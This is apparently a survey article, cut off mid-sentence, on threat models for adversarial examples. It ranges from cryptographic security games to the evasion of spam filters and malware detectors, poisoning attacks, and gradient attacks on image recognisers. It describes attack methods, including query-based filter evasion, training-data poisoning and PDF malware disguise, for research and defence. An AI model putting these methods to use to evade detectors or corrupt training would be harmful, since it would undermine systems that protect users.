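# Threat models and security definitions for adversarial examples

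## Adversarial examples, threat models and security games

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model err. It may be an email worded to slip past a spam filter, a malicious program rewritten until a virus detector no longer flags it, or a photograph with faint noise that makes an image recogniser report the wrong object. Researchers have studied such inputs since at least 2004. Most of those who build defences now measure success by letting the attacker change an ordinary input slightly, within a fixed numerical limit, and counting how often the model still answers correctly. Cryptographers also have to show that a system withstands attack, and they have developed strict conventions for defining security. Researchers disagree about whether the machine learning measure meets those conventions and whether it has much to do with what attackers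 want.

### Classifiers and their errors

Most of this research concerns classifiers, which are functions that take an input and return one label from a fixed list. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses C for the classifier, x for the input and y for the true label, where x is a list of d numbers and each label is one of L classes. For a spam filter, L is 2. For an image recogniser, x holds the brightness of every pixel, and L may be as high as a thousand.

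Engineers train C by adjusting its parameters, the model's internal numbers, until its labels agree with those on a large collection of examples. They then run it on a test set kept out of training, and the share it gets wrong is the test error. The test error is a good estimate of how often the classifier will err on fresh inputs from the same source, but a poor guide to what happens when someone searches for errors. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, gives the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it deliberately may find it within hours.

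Researchers have not agreed on a single definition of an adversarial example. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad one from Ian Goodfellow and others, which covers any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a mistake. The input needs no other special property, so a spam image composed from scratch qualifies. In principle, so does camouflage that fools a human guard, since the definition does not require a neural network or even machine learning. Many papers use the term more narrowly, for a small alteration of an input that the model had handled correctly. This usage grew out of a 2013 result on image recognisers. The narrow usage builds a limit on the attacker into the definition, which makes it awkward to ask whether the limit is sensible. With the broad definition, researchers have to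 state the limit separately and defend it.

### Norms and the norm ball

The usual limit is a distance. Take a grey image of three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 (black) to 255 (white), say x = (100, 150, 200). An attacker submits x′ = (103, 150, 196) in its place. The change is δ = (3, 0, −4), and a norm turns that list into a single number for its size. Three norms are common:

- L0 counts the pixels that changed. Here it is 2.
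- L2 is ordinary straight-line length, √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5.
- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any one pixel, here 4.

L2 and L∞ are both Lp norms. The Lp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. As p grows, the largest entry dominates, and L∞ is the limit. L0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change does not double the number of changed entries, but the literature treats it as one.

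The choice of norm matters because a change that is small under one norm can be large under another. Turning the first pixel white is the change (155, 0, 0), which has an L0 size of 1 and an L∞ size of 155. Brightening the whole image by four steps is the change (4, 4, 4), which has an L0 size of 3 and an L∞ size of 4. An attacker with a budget of one pixel can make only the first of these changes, and an attacker with an L∞ budget of 4 can make only the second.

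A norm ball is the set of all inputs x′ within a fixed distance ε (epsilon) of a given input x, meaning that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε. The radius ε is the perturbation budget. With L∞ and ε = 8, each of the three pixels may take any of 17 values, from 8 below its original brightness to 8 above, so the ball is a cube containing 17³ = 4,913 images. (Papers usually rescale brightness to run from 0 to 1, which makes this budget 8/255.) With L2 and the same ε, the ball is a sphere inside that cube. With L0 and ε = 1, it contains every image that differs from x in at most one pixel, by any amount.

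A realistic ball contains too many images to check one by one. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 brightness values, and its L∞ ball at ε = 8 can hold 17³⁰⁷² images, a number with 3,780 digits. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the worst point in the ball is NP-hard in general, meaning that no efficient method for all cases is known or expected. In practice, an attack searches the ball, typically by starting at x and repeatedly changing the image in a direction that increases the model's error. If the search fails, the model may be robust or the search may have been poor, and the score alone does not show which.

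Counting a change of label inside the ball as an error assumes that changes that are small under the chosen metric don't alter the input's true class. Carlini and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and acknowledge that the right metric depends on the task. For malware, distance may be irrelevant, since the attacker only needs the altered program to remain harmful and evade the detector.

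### The parts of a threat model

A threat model is a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted actions. Carlini and colleagues regard it as part of the defence because a scientific claim must be falsifiable. No claim of robustness would hold against an attacker with no limits, who could flip bits in the network's stored parameters or alter a picture so heavily that it shows something else. But if researchers leave the limits of their defence's threat model vague, they can dismiss every successful attack as outside what they meant.

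An untargeted attacker wins if C(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attacker wins only if C(x′) = y*, where y* is a particular wrong label. Untargeted attacks are easier, because every targeted success is also an untargeted one. Gilmer and colleagues use this fact to check published results. If a defence reportedly does better against untargeted attackers than against targeted ones, the attack used to test it was probably faulty. In some applications, only errors in one direction matter. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to be classified as benign and gains nothing from the reverse.

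The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the model's parameters and everything else about it, to black-box, where the attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Black-box access varies with how many queries the attacker may make and whether the model returns only a label or also probabilities. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) uses a four-level scale of white-box, gray-box, black-box and no-box, where no-box means the attacker has no access to the model.

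Most of the later argument depends on which actions the attacker is permitted. A threat model must specify where the attacker starts and what the attacker may then do. Under the strictest rules, the attacker receives a randomly drawn image and must return one that no human could tell from it, while under the loosest, the attacker may submit anything. Under the standard rules in the defence literature, the attacker starts from a randomly drawn image and may submit any image within a norm ball around it.

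An attack breaks a defence only if it falls within the defence's stated threat model. Suppose a paper claims robustness to L2 changes of size up to 1.5, and someone fools the model with a change that is small in L∞ but exceeds that L2 limit. Carlini and colleagues call such a result important and useful, since it suggests that the defence may be of limited use in practice, but they don't count it as a break. This is a fair way to judge the paper's claim, but it also means that a defence can stay unbroken for years even if its threat model excludes every attack that anyone wants to make.

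### A security game for encryption

Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), who propose their own game for AI systems in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, write that early cryptographers justified their algorithms by heuristic argument and that people considered an algorithm secure until someone found an attack. Research on adversarial examples was in a similar state in 2019, when Carlini and colleagues observed that other researchers quickly found flaws in most papers proposing defences. Cryptography changed when researchers developed a way to define security before trying to prove it.

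A security game is a precise procedure between a challenger, who runs the system honestly, and an attacker, who wins by doing something that a secure system should make infeasible. The game is a probability experiment, and the definition of security is a bound on how often the attacker wins. Keeler and Smyth (2026) stress in *Secrecy and Verifiability*, a tutorial on electronic voting, that nobody has to play the game.

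Consider what "secure" should mean for encryption. That the attacker cannot read the message is too weak. UNCG's *Formal Models for Cryptography*, a course handout from the University of North Carolina at Greensboro, has the example of a cipher that leaks only whether the message, read as a number, is odd or even. If the message is either "attack" or "retreat", and one is odd and the other even, the leak gives away the battle plan. The ciphertext (the encrypted message) should therefore reveal nothing about the content, and cryptographers test for this by asking whether an attacker can tell two encryptions apart. The game, known as indistinguishability under chosen-plaintext attack, goes as follows:

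1. Setup: the challenger generates a random secret key. Its length is the security parameter, λ.
2. Oracle access: the attacker may send messages of any kind and receive their encryptions. An oracle is a device that answers such queries without revealing the key.
3. Challenge: the attacker names two messages of equal length. The challenger flips a fair coin, encrypts one of them accordingly, and sends back the result.
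4. Guess: the attacker may query the oracle again, even with the same two messages, and then has to say which one the challenger encrypted.
5. Winning condition: the guess is right.

An attacker can win half the time by guessing, so cryptographers measure the attacker's advantage, which is the distance between the probability of winning and 1/2. Suppose the cipher is deterministic, so that the same message always produces the same ciphertext, and the two messages are "Yes" and "No". The attacker asks the oracle to encrypt "Yes", compares the result with the challenge, and wins every time. The advantage is 1/2, the largest possible. As UNCG points out, this attack defeats every deterministic scheme, however scrambled the output looks, which is why practical encryption adds fresh randomness to each message.

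Requiring an advantage of exactly zero would be too strict, because the attacker can always guess the key. A guess at a 128-bit key succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸, which CS 161's *Symmetric-Key Encryption*, a textbook chapter from a Berkeley security course, treats as too small to matter. In general, the advantage must be negligible, meaning that for every constant c, it falls below 1/λᶜ once the key length λ is large enough. The function 2^(−λ) meets this requirement, since each extra bit of key halves the attacker's chance, but 1/λ² does not. At λ = 128, 1/λ² is 1 in 16,384, and doubling the key length only divides it by four.

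The definition also limits the attacker to efficient methods, meaning randomised algorithms whose running time grows no faster than some polynomial in λ. This limit rules out trying all 2¹²⁸ keys, which would take about 10²⁸ years at a millisecond each, but it does not otherwise restrict the attacker's strategy. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker, including one using a method nobody has yet thought of, has a negligible advantage.

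No experiment could establish a claim of that kind. Cryptographers instead argue by reduction. They show that anyone who wins the game could also solve another problem that they believe to be hard, so the result is conditional on that problem being hard. UNCG identifies only one encryption scheme with an unconditional proof, the one-time pad, which needs a new random key as long as the message each time. People trust AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, because after many years the best known attack is still to try the keys one by one. Cryptography therefore also relies on a record of failed attacks, but only for a few components that many people have studied.

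The game also restricts the attacker. The two messages must have the same length, because practical ciphers reveal length and hiding it would require padding every message to the size of the longest. CS 161 presents this restriction as a concession to practice. A scheme that is secure in one game may also be insecure in another. Counter mode, a common way of encrypting long messages, is secure in the game above if the underlying cipher is sound. It is insecure if the attacker can also request decryptions of anything except the challenge ciphertext, because the attacker can flip one bit of the challenge, have the altered version decrypted, and tell from the result which message was encrypted.

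### Kerckhoffs's principle

Throughout the game, the attacker knows how the encryption works and lacks only the key. This convention goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883). Petitcolas restates it in modern terms in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, writing that the security of a system must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that everything else should be considered public knowledge.

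Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to classifiers: a defence has to work against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. This is the main argument for white-box testing, since a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, and the converse does not hold. They do let the defender keep a small secret, provided it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. Fresh randomness for each input is acceptable, but a fixed random vector added to every output is not, because the attacker can recover it by subtracting the known model's output. A trained network's parameters are an awkward choice of secret by the same test, since replacing them means retraining the network.

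### The norm ball as a game

The standard rules can be written in the same form. The challenger trains a classifier C and, in the white-box version, gives it to the attacker. The challenger then draws a test input x with true label y. The attacker returns some x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and wins if C(x′) ≠ y. Carlini and colleagues defend this norm-ball constraint largely because it is precise. They concede that it is highly limited and does not match real threats perfectly. But they think, without offering proof, that a model that fails inside the ball will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

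A norm-ball definition of robustness resembles the encryption game, but the resemblance may be superficial, depending on which of three features of the game it shares. First, the rule that the two messages must have equal length has a stated reason, and a perturbation budget of 8/255 needs one too. Second, cryptographers require that every efficient attacker have only a negligible advantage, whereas defence papers report the share of test inputs on which a particular attack failed. Third, the encryption game captures something that users of encryption want, which is that an eavesdropper learns nothing from the ciphertext.

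## Spam filters and the first attacker taxonomies, 2004 to 2014

Between 2004 and 2014, most researchers who modelled attacks on classifiers had spam filters, malware detectors or network intrusion detectors in mind. These systems had real opponents. A spammer wants an advertisement to reach the inbox and still sell something, and a malware author wants a file to get past the scanner and still run. Researchers also limited the attacker in these models, but they usually based the limit on what the attacker would have to give up to disguise an attack.

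### The cheapest disguise

By 2004, spammers had learned to fool filters by inserting innocent words and by breaking up suspicious ones with stray punctuation. Filter makers rebuilt their filters by hand, and the spammers tried something else. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) tried to automate the defender's half of this cycle by treating it as a game with costs. The spammer alters a message x into x′. Changing feature i costs Wᵢ, the total cost W(x, x′) is the sum over all changes, and every spam message that gets through earns a fixed gain. The spammer looks for the lowest-cost change that fools the filter and makes that change only if its cost is less than the gain. The model has no other limit on the size of a change.

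The filter in their study is naive Bayes, the standard spam filter of the time. It gives each word a weight, the logarithm of the ratio of the word's frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. The filter starts from a value that reflects how common spam is, adds the weights of the words in the message, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

Take a filter with a starting value of −1.5 and a threshold of 0, and a spam message that contains the word "free" and neither of the other two words below. (The full model also gives weight to a word's absence, which this example folds into the starting value.)

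| Word | Weight | Spammer's option | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| free | +4 | remove it | 5 |
| meeting | −2 | add it | 1 |
| linguistics | −3 | add it | 2 |

The message scores −1.5 + 4 = 2.5, so the filter flags it. Adding "meeting" lowers the score most per unit of cost, but leaves it at 0.5, which is still too high. Adding "linguistics" instead brings the score to −0.5 at a cost of 2. Adding both words would cost 3, and removing "free" would cost 5. Adding "linguistics" is therefore the lowest-cost way past the filter, and a spammer who gains 4 from a delivered message will do it. Finding the lowest-cost combination among thousands of words is NP-hard, but Dalvi and colleagues give a fast method that rounds the weights and comes as close to the optimum as one likes.

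The defender can run the same calculation in advance. Suppose a month's mail includes 122 spam and 10 legitimate messages that contain "free" alone, and 3 spam and 5 legitimate messages that contain both "free" and "linguistics". These counts match the scores above, since ln(122/10) is about 2.5 and ln(3/5) is about −0.5. Once the spammers add "linguistics" to their 122 messages, the combination appears in 125 spam messages and 5 legitimate ones, so a filter rebuilt on these counts blocks it. The rebuilt filter no longer blocks "free" alone, because a spammer who follows the optimal strategy would no longer send it, and the 10 legitimate messages get through.

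Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on mail from a linguistics mailing list, with 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. They set the spammer's gain at 20 and the cost of a word at 1, which allows up to 20 changes. In a second scenario the cost was 0.1 per character, and in a third the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. The table shows how many spam messages each filter missed when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message was ten times that for missing spam.

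| Spammer's options | Ordinary filter | Rebuilt filter |
|---|---|---|
| No changes | 94 | not tested |
| Add up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Add up to 200 characters | 477 | 94 |
| Replace up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The recovery is impressive, but it depends on the spammer making exactly the move the filter was rebuilt to counter. The model assumes that both sides know each other's costs and that the spammer believes the old filter is still in place. In the worked example, a spammer who ignored the theory and sent "free" undisguised would get past the rebuilt filter. That filter is optimal against a single strategy, whereas an encryption scheme has to withstand every efficient one. Dalvi and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when they let the game continue for many rounds. The innocent words that spammers added in one round stopped being useful in the next, so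 spammers dropped them, and the words then became useful again. As a result, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels. Later researchers analysed the order of moves using leader-follower games.

### Attacking a filter by asking it questions

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that a spammer rarely knows a filter's weights. Their attacker starts with one message that the filter blocks, one that it passes, and a test account. The attacker can send any message to the account and see whether it arrives, which makes the filter an oracle like the one in the encryption game. The attacker also has a cost function, which measures how far a message departs from the ideal sales pitch. In its linear form, the cost is

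a(x) = Σ aᵢ |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|,

where xᵃ is the ideal message and aᵢ is the price of changing feature i. Removing the product's name, for instance, would cost more than removing most other words.

The attacker only needs to find a passing message whose cost is at most k times the lowest possible, and can do so without reconstructing the filter. Lowd and Meek call a class of filters "ACRE k-learnable" (from adversarial classifier reverse engineering) if some algorithm always finds such a message with a number of queries at most polynomial in the number of features and the sizes of the filter and the two starting messages.

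They proved two results about linear filters, which add up feature weights as naive Bayes does. If the features are continuous, the attacker can get as close to the lowest cost as desired. The attacker changes the blocked message's features one at a time to match the passing message until the filter's decision changes, which shows that the last feature changed has some weight. Near that boundary, the attacker varies the other features one at a time to estimate their weights relative to that feature's weight. Because score and cost are both linear, the lowest-cost disguise changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost.

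Words that are either present or absent are harder to handle. Even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-hard. If every change costs the same, though, the attacker can still get within a factor of two of the minimum:

1. Start from the legitimate message, and treat it as the ideal spam message with a great many changes.
2. Undo any change that the filter does not require.
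3. Look for two remaining changes that one other change could replace, and make the swap if the message still passes.
4. Repeat until neither step helps.

The factor of two comes from the third step. Suppose a passing message existed with fewer than half as many changes as the current one. Its best change would lower the score by more than the current message's two weakest changes combined, so the attacker could still make a swap.

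Lowd and Meek tried an optimised version on two linear spam classifiers, a naive Bayes model and a maximum entropy model, both trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They gave the attacker either 23,000 dictionary words, the 1,000 most common words in the training mail, or 1,000 random words.

| Filter and word list | Median words changed | Median queries |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, dictionary | 23 | 261,000 |
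| Naive Bayes, common words | 34 | 25,000 |
| Naive Bayes, random words | 31 | 23,000 |
| Maximum entropy, dictionary | 10 | 119,000 |
| Maximum entropy, common words | 12 | 10,000 |
| Maximum entropy, random words | 12 | 9,000 |

More than half of the disguises needed at most 17% more word changes than the optimum, and the worst needed 50% more. These figures exclude runs in which the attacker never found a first word that affected the filter's decision, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against the other filter. Lowd and Meek thought a real spammer could usually overcome this failure by trying a different pair of starting messages or adjusting the subject line.

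The definition borrows polynomial limits from complexity theory, as cryptography does, but these limits suit spam filtering poorly. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that a filter may have hundreds of thousands of features, so even a polynomial number of queries can be more than a real attacker could send. But the attacker can stop at the first message whose cost is low enough, without having to come within a proven factor of the minimum cost. Spam filters also have no setting comparable to the length of a cryptographic key, which can be increased until an attack becomes impractical.

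*Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extended the polynomial result from linear filters to any classifier whose accepted or rejected inputs form a convex set, one with no dents or holes. The attacker does not need to map the classifier's boundary. Huang and colleagues add that the methods need only polynomially many queries when cost is an L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. For Lp costs in general, the methods are often inefficient, and in those cases no other query-based method is efficient either. Lp distances were therefore part of the theory of attacks on classifiers before image recognition made them standard, and whether a classifier counted as secure could already depend on which distance a researcher chose.

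### Three axes for sorting attacks

Many filters and detectors retrain on the data they receive, so an attacker can corrupt their training as well as evade detection. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) classified both kinds of attack along three axes. Huang and colleagues (2011), a group that included some of the same researchers, kept these axes and illustrated them with attacks from their own experiments.

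The first axis, influence, separates causative attacks, which alter the training data, from exploratory attacks, which use probes or crafted inputs without affecting training. A spammer who adds words common in legitimate email is making an exploratory attack. Huang and colleagues describe a causative attack on a detector that learns the normal pattern of network traffic and raises an alarm at unusual surges. An attacker who plans to flood a target first sends extra traffic, called chaff, along the same route during training, so that the detector learns to treat large swings there as normal. In one version of the attack, chaff that raised average traffic on the links by 10% increased the share of floods the detector missed from 3.67% to 28%. An attacker can also start with very little chaff and add more each week, so that each week's detector accepts most of it as normal.

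An attack's specificity ranges from targeted to indiscriminate. In a targeted attack on SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter, the attacker wants the filter to block one particular legitimate email, such as an order sent to a competitor. The attacker guesses some of the words the email will contain and sends the victim junk mail full of them. Training on the junk mail raises those words' spam scores, which makes SpamBayes more likely to block the real email.

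The last axis is the security property that the attack violates. An integrity attack gets something harmful accepted, as the traffic attack does. An availability attack causes so many errors of both kinds that people stop using the system. In the dictionary attack on SpamBayes, for example, the attacker sends emails containing as many as 90,000 different words. Training the filter on these emails raises the spam score of nearly every word in its vocabulary, so it starts filtering out legitimate mail and the user turns it off. Huang and colleagues added privacy as a third property, which an attacker violates by using a classifier's outputs to infer confidential facts about its training data.

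The causative examples were demonstrations by researchers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the known attacks by actual spammers were mostly exploratory attacks on integrity. The norm-ball game covers only the exploratory side of the first axis, since its attacker never influences the training data.

Both groups assumed that attackers know the learning algorithm, and Huang and colleagues cite Kerckhoffs's principle as the reason. They also warn that assuming the attacker knows too much makes the analysis needlessly pessimistic. In the traffic study they therefore compared an attacker who knew nothing about current traffic, one who could see traffic on a single link, and one who could see traffic across the whole network, including future traffic.

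Huang and colleagues handled the attacker's permitted actions in a similar way. Under an insertion model, the attacker may create a few data points with any content, which suits a spammer. Under an alteration model, the attacker may change any of the data but only to a limited extent, which suits someone who adds traffic to a shared network. They require each restriction to be justified by the application. For example, a spammer controls the text of an email but not its arrival time or the information that mail servers add, and an attacker on a network cannot exceed the physical capacity of its links.

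### Worst-case deletion

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, defined robustness in a form much closer to the norm ball. They wanted a classifier that still works after an opponent deletes up to K features from each input by setting them to zero. A deleted feature could be a word that a spammer leaves out or a dead pixel in a camera, so their opponent partly represented hardware failure. The permitted inputs form part of an L0 ball of radius K, because up to K entries may change, but only to zero.

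The classifier is linear, with weights w, and the true label y is +1 or −1. A standard way to train such a model is to minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y w·x), which is zero when the model is right by a comfortable margin and grows as the margin shrinks. Globerson and Roweis replaced it with the loss after the most damaging deletion,

max(0, 1 − y w·x + s),

where s is the sum of the K largest contributions y wⱼxⱼ that individual features make to the correct answer. Suppose three words contribute 3, 1 and 1 to the correct verdict on an email. The margin is 5, and deleting the best word leaves 2. Weights that contribute 2, 2 and 1 give the same margin but leave 3 after the worst deletion, so training favours them. The opponent's choice is easy to compute for a linear classifier, and the whole training problem becomes a quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently.

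In tests on pairs of handwritten digits, Globerson and Roweis deleted up to 150 of the 784 pixels in each image, and the new classifier's error rose more slowly than that of an ordinary support vector machine. On one of two spam collections, the new classifier did better for up to about 20 deleted words, after which both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. But the deletions in the digit tests were random, so these results are weak evidence of robustness to an opponent who picks the worst pixels. Globerson and Roweis also tuned the limit K on held-out data, so its value reflects what improved the classifier rather than what an attacker could do. For telling 4s from 7s with 50 deleted pixels, the error stopped falling at about K = 25.

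Their pictures of the worst-case deletions also show the limit. With 50 pixels removed, a 5 looks much like a 3, an 8 like a 5, and a 9 like a 7. The assumption that small changes don't change the true class was thus already doubtful in 2006 for a simple model of handwritten digits.

### Simulating the attacker before deployment

Battista Biggio and his co-authors combined these strands into a procedure for designers. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017), first published in 2014, describes an attacker by goal, knowledge, capability and strategy. The goal combines two of the earlier axes, specificity and the property violated. Knowledge is what the attacker knows about the classifier, and capability is the attacker's control over training and test data. A rational attacker's strategy is to alter the data in whatever way best serves the goal within those limits.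 A designer who has specified the goal, knowledge and capability can therefore work out the strategy, generate data that such an attacker would produce, and test the classifier on it.

This makes the defence proactive, meaning that the defender simulates attacks before deployment and changes the design in response. The rebuilt spam filter of 2004 was an early example. A reactive defender waits for an attack, studies it and repairs the system, which was the cycle that Dalvi and colleagues hoped to escape. Proactive defence spares users from being the first to discover a weakness, but it depends on how accurate the attacker model is, whereas a reactive defender learns what attackers really do.

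*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) applied the approach to detectors of malicious PDF files. The attacker follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input moves the classifier's score fastest. For a linear filter the gradient is the list of weights, but the method also works on neural networks and other nonlinear models. The group simulated attackers with increasing knowledge and freedom to alter files, and found that these attackers could easily evade the detectors. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey from the same research group, claims this as the first demonstration that optimisation-based attacks defeat learning algorithms, ahead of the discovery of adversarial examples for deep networks.

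A security evaluation curve plots a classifier's performance against the strength of the attack. Globerson and Roweis had plotted error against the number of deleted features, and Huang and colleagues had plotted the share of legitimate mail that SpamBayes misclassified against the share of its training data that the attacker controlled. Robust accuracy at a single perturbation budget is one point on such a curve. The full curve is more useful to a buyer, because one filter may do better against weak attacks and another against strong ones. It also lets a researcher put off choosing a budget, although the researcher must still choose a unit for attack strength.

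### Units tied to the attack

This literature measured attacks in words, characters, deleted features, extra traffic and objects in a file. Some of the resulting limits are equivalent to norm balls. If every word is either present or absent and every change has the same weight, Lowd and Meek's cost is both the L0 and the L1 distance from the ideal message. Unlike in a pixel limit such as 8/255, each unit in these limits corresponds to something the attacker does, and often would rather avoid.

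Dalvi and colleagues set the spammer's gain from a delivered message at 20 for their experiments, but did not measure what such a message was worth. Counting changed words also measures the harm to a sales pitch only roughly, since a good synonym may do none. Li and Vorobeychik's *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* examined attackers who replace one feature with another that serves the same purpose, and found severe shortcomings in the common practice of reducing the number of features a classifier uses.

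Malicious PDF files are the clearest example of how an application can shape the permitted region. A PDF consists of objects such as pages, fonts and scripts. The attacks reviewed in *Digital Investigation of PDF Files* (2017) only add content. Some put harmless material into a malicious file, others hide malicious material in a harmless one, and the more sophisticated attacks make as few modifications as possible. The reason for only adding, according to *PDF-Malware* (2021), is that removing an object usually changes what the file does, whereas most PDF readers handle added objects without trouble. The paper also tested a neural network trained to detect malicious files by adding objects to such files until their object counts resembled those of normal PDFs. More than 98% of the altered files evaded the network.

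This attacker's changes are limited by the need to keep the file working as malware. Gilmer and colleagues later included this kind of constraint when they sorted the rules on attackers' inputs into five kinds. A norm ball around the original file's object counts would not capture it, because the ball would permit deletions that break the malware and forbid large additions that are easy to make.

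## Small perturbations become the standard rule, 2013 to 2017

The standard rules grew out of an attempt to understand neural networks. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) studied what image recognisers learn and how they behave on images very close to ones they classify correctly. Researchers had generally assumed that networks classify those nearby images correctly too, since a tiny change to a photograph does not normally alter what it shows. The paper describes no attacker, and none of the 13 works it cites concerns spam, malware or any other security problem.

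To test the assumption, they took an image x, picked a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the classifier f give that label:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ.

Here m is the number of pixel values, and the second condition keeps each of them between black and white. They could not solve this exactly for a neural network, so they minimised a weighted sum of the size of r and the network's loss, a number that is high when the network gives l a low probability. They then adjusted the weight until they found a small change that made the network classify the image as l.

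Szegedy et al. (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found a small perturbation that caused misclassification for every image they tried, on every network. AlexNet, a leading image recogniser of the time, labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although people could hardly tell them from the originals. According to *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), the group had expected the objects or the background to change substantially.

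The changes also caused far more errors than random noise did. On MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, an average change of 0.058 per pixel (where black to white is 1) was enough to make one network wrong about every training image. Random noise of size 0.1 caused it no errors. Some of the altered digits also fooled a second network that the group had trained on entirely different images. This network got 5.9% of them wrong, and 43% when the group enlarged the changes to 0.1. Random noise of that size gave it an error rate of 2.7%. This property, known as transfer, later let attackers fool models whose internals they could not see.

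These experiments measured the size of the perturbation r, and the surprising result was how small it was. Keeping r small became a rule for attackers only later.

### One gradient step and a copied label

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation for adversarial examples and a much faster attack. A linear model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves each of n pixels by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average absolute weight. The total effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than ε. With ε = 0.007 and m = 0.1, the score rises by about 0.5 for a 784-pixel image of a digit and by about 105 for a photograph with 150,528 pixel values.

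Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are close enough to linear for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method calculates how the loss J changes with each pixel and keeps only the signs:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the network's parameters. If the gradient at three pixels is (0.2, −3, 0.01) and ε is 8, the attack adds 8 to the first and third pixels and subtracts 8 from the second. It always changes pixels by the full budget, so it ends at a corner of the L∞ ball. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this single step fooled one network on 89.4% of the altered images, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%.

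The explanation has held up less well than the attack. Carlini and Wagner wrote in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) that it appeared to be true. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its altered version lay in different linear regions of the network, which contradicts the explanation's main assumption. The network was also less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction.

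Goodfellow and colleagues based the L∞ limit on the precision of the data. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which discards differences smaller than 1/255 of the range. A classifier should ignore changes too small to be recorded, so x and x′ should get the same label if every pixel differs by less than that amount. This argument supports only tiny budgets. For the budget of 0.25 on MNIST, they argued instead that nearly all the pixels are black or white and that people can still read the altered digits.

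The ball also lets a program score millions of attacks without anyone looking at them, an advantage that probably did more to make it popular. Scoring a classifier on a new input requires knowing the correct label. If an attacker composes a spam image from scratch, a person must decide whether it is spam. But if the attacker's image lies close to a test image that people have already labelled "7", a researcher can assume that it is also a 7. Goodfellow and colleagues mention this in passing when they compare training on adversarial examples to asking a human for new labels, with the human replaced by a "heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". The copied label is wrong if the perturbation changes the true class.

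In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (2014), Goodfellow and colleagues gave each altered digit the label of the original, mainly to train better classifiers. Adding altered digits to the training data cut a network's error on ordinary test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network reached 0.78%. The larger network's error on fast-gradient attacks fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Goodfellow later co-wrote "Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" with Gilmer and others, which described the games in defence papers as "abstract, toy games". The 2014 paper does not call the norm ball a toy problem, so readers who wanted a security test could take it for one.

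### What survived of the older taxonomies

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) brought the security vocabulary to neural networks. It cites Barreno and colleagues' taxonomy and Biggio and colleagues' evaluation framework, and it sorts attackers by goal and knowledge.

The four goals, in order, are to lower the network's confidence, to cause any error, to cause a chosen error, and to make a particular input receive a particular wrong label. The five levels of knowledge range from having the training data and the whole network to having seen only some inputs with their outputs. Papernot and colleagues compare an attacker at this last level to a cryptanalyst who holds some messages and their encryptions. They compare an attacker who can submit their own inputs to one mounting a chosen-plaintext attack, as in the encryption game.

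"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings" left out attacks on training data and considered only attacks on integrity, dropping much of the earlier taxonomy. The second axis of its own taxonomy is labelled "capabilities" but covers only what the attacker knows or can find out. A formula instead describes what the attacker may do to the input, as the smallest change δ that makes the network give the chosen output. Older frameworks had derived such limits from the application.

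Papernot and colleagues tested whether people still gave altered images their original labels. Their attack on MNIST changed 4.02% of the pixels on average and produced the chosen wrong label 97.1% of the time. The 349 people they recruited online correctly classified 95.3% of the unaltered digits, about 90% of those with up to 14.29% of their pixels altered, and 71% of those with more. The results gave some support for the limit on the attacker, but only for one kind of change to one kind of image.

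### Attack as constrained optimisation

Carlini and Wagner put the earlier attacks into a common form. The attacker wants to

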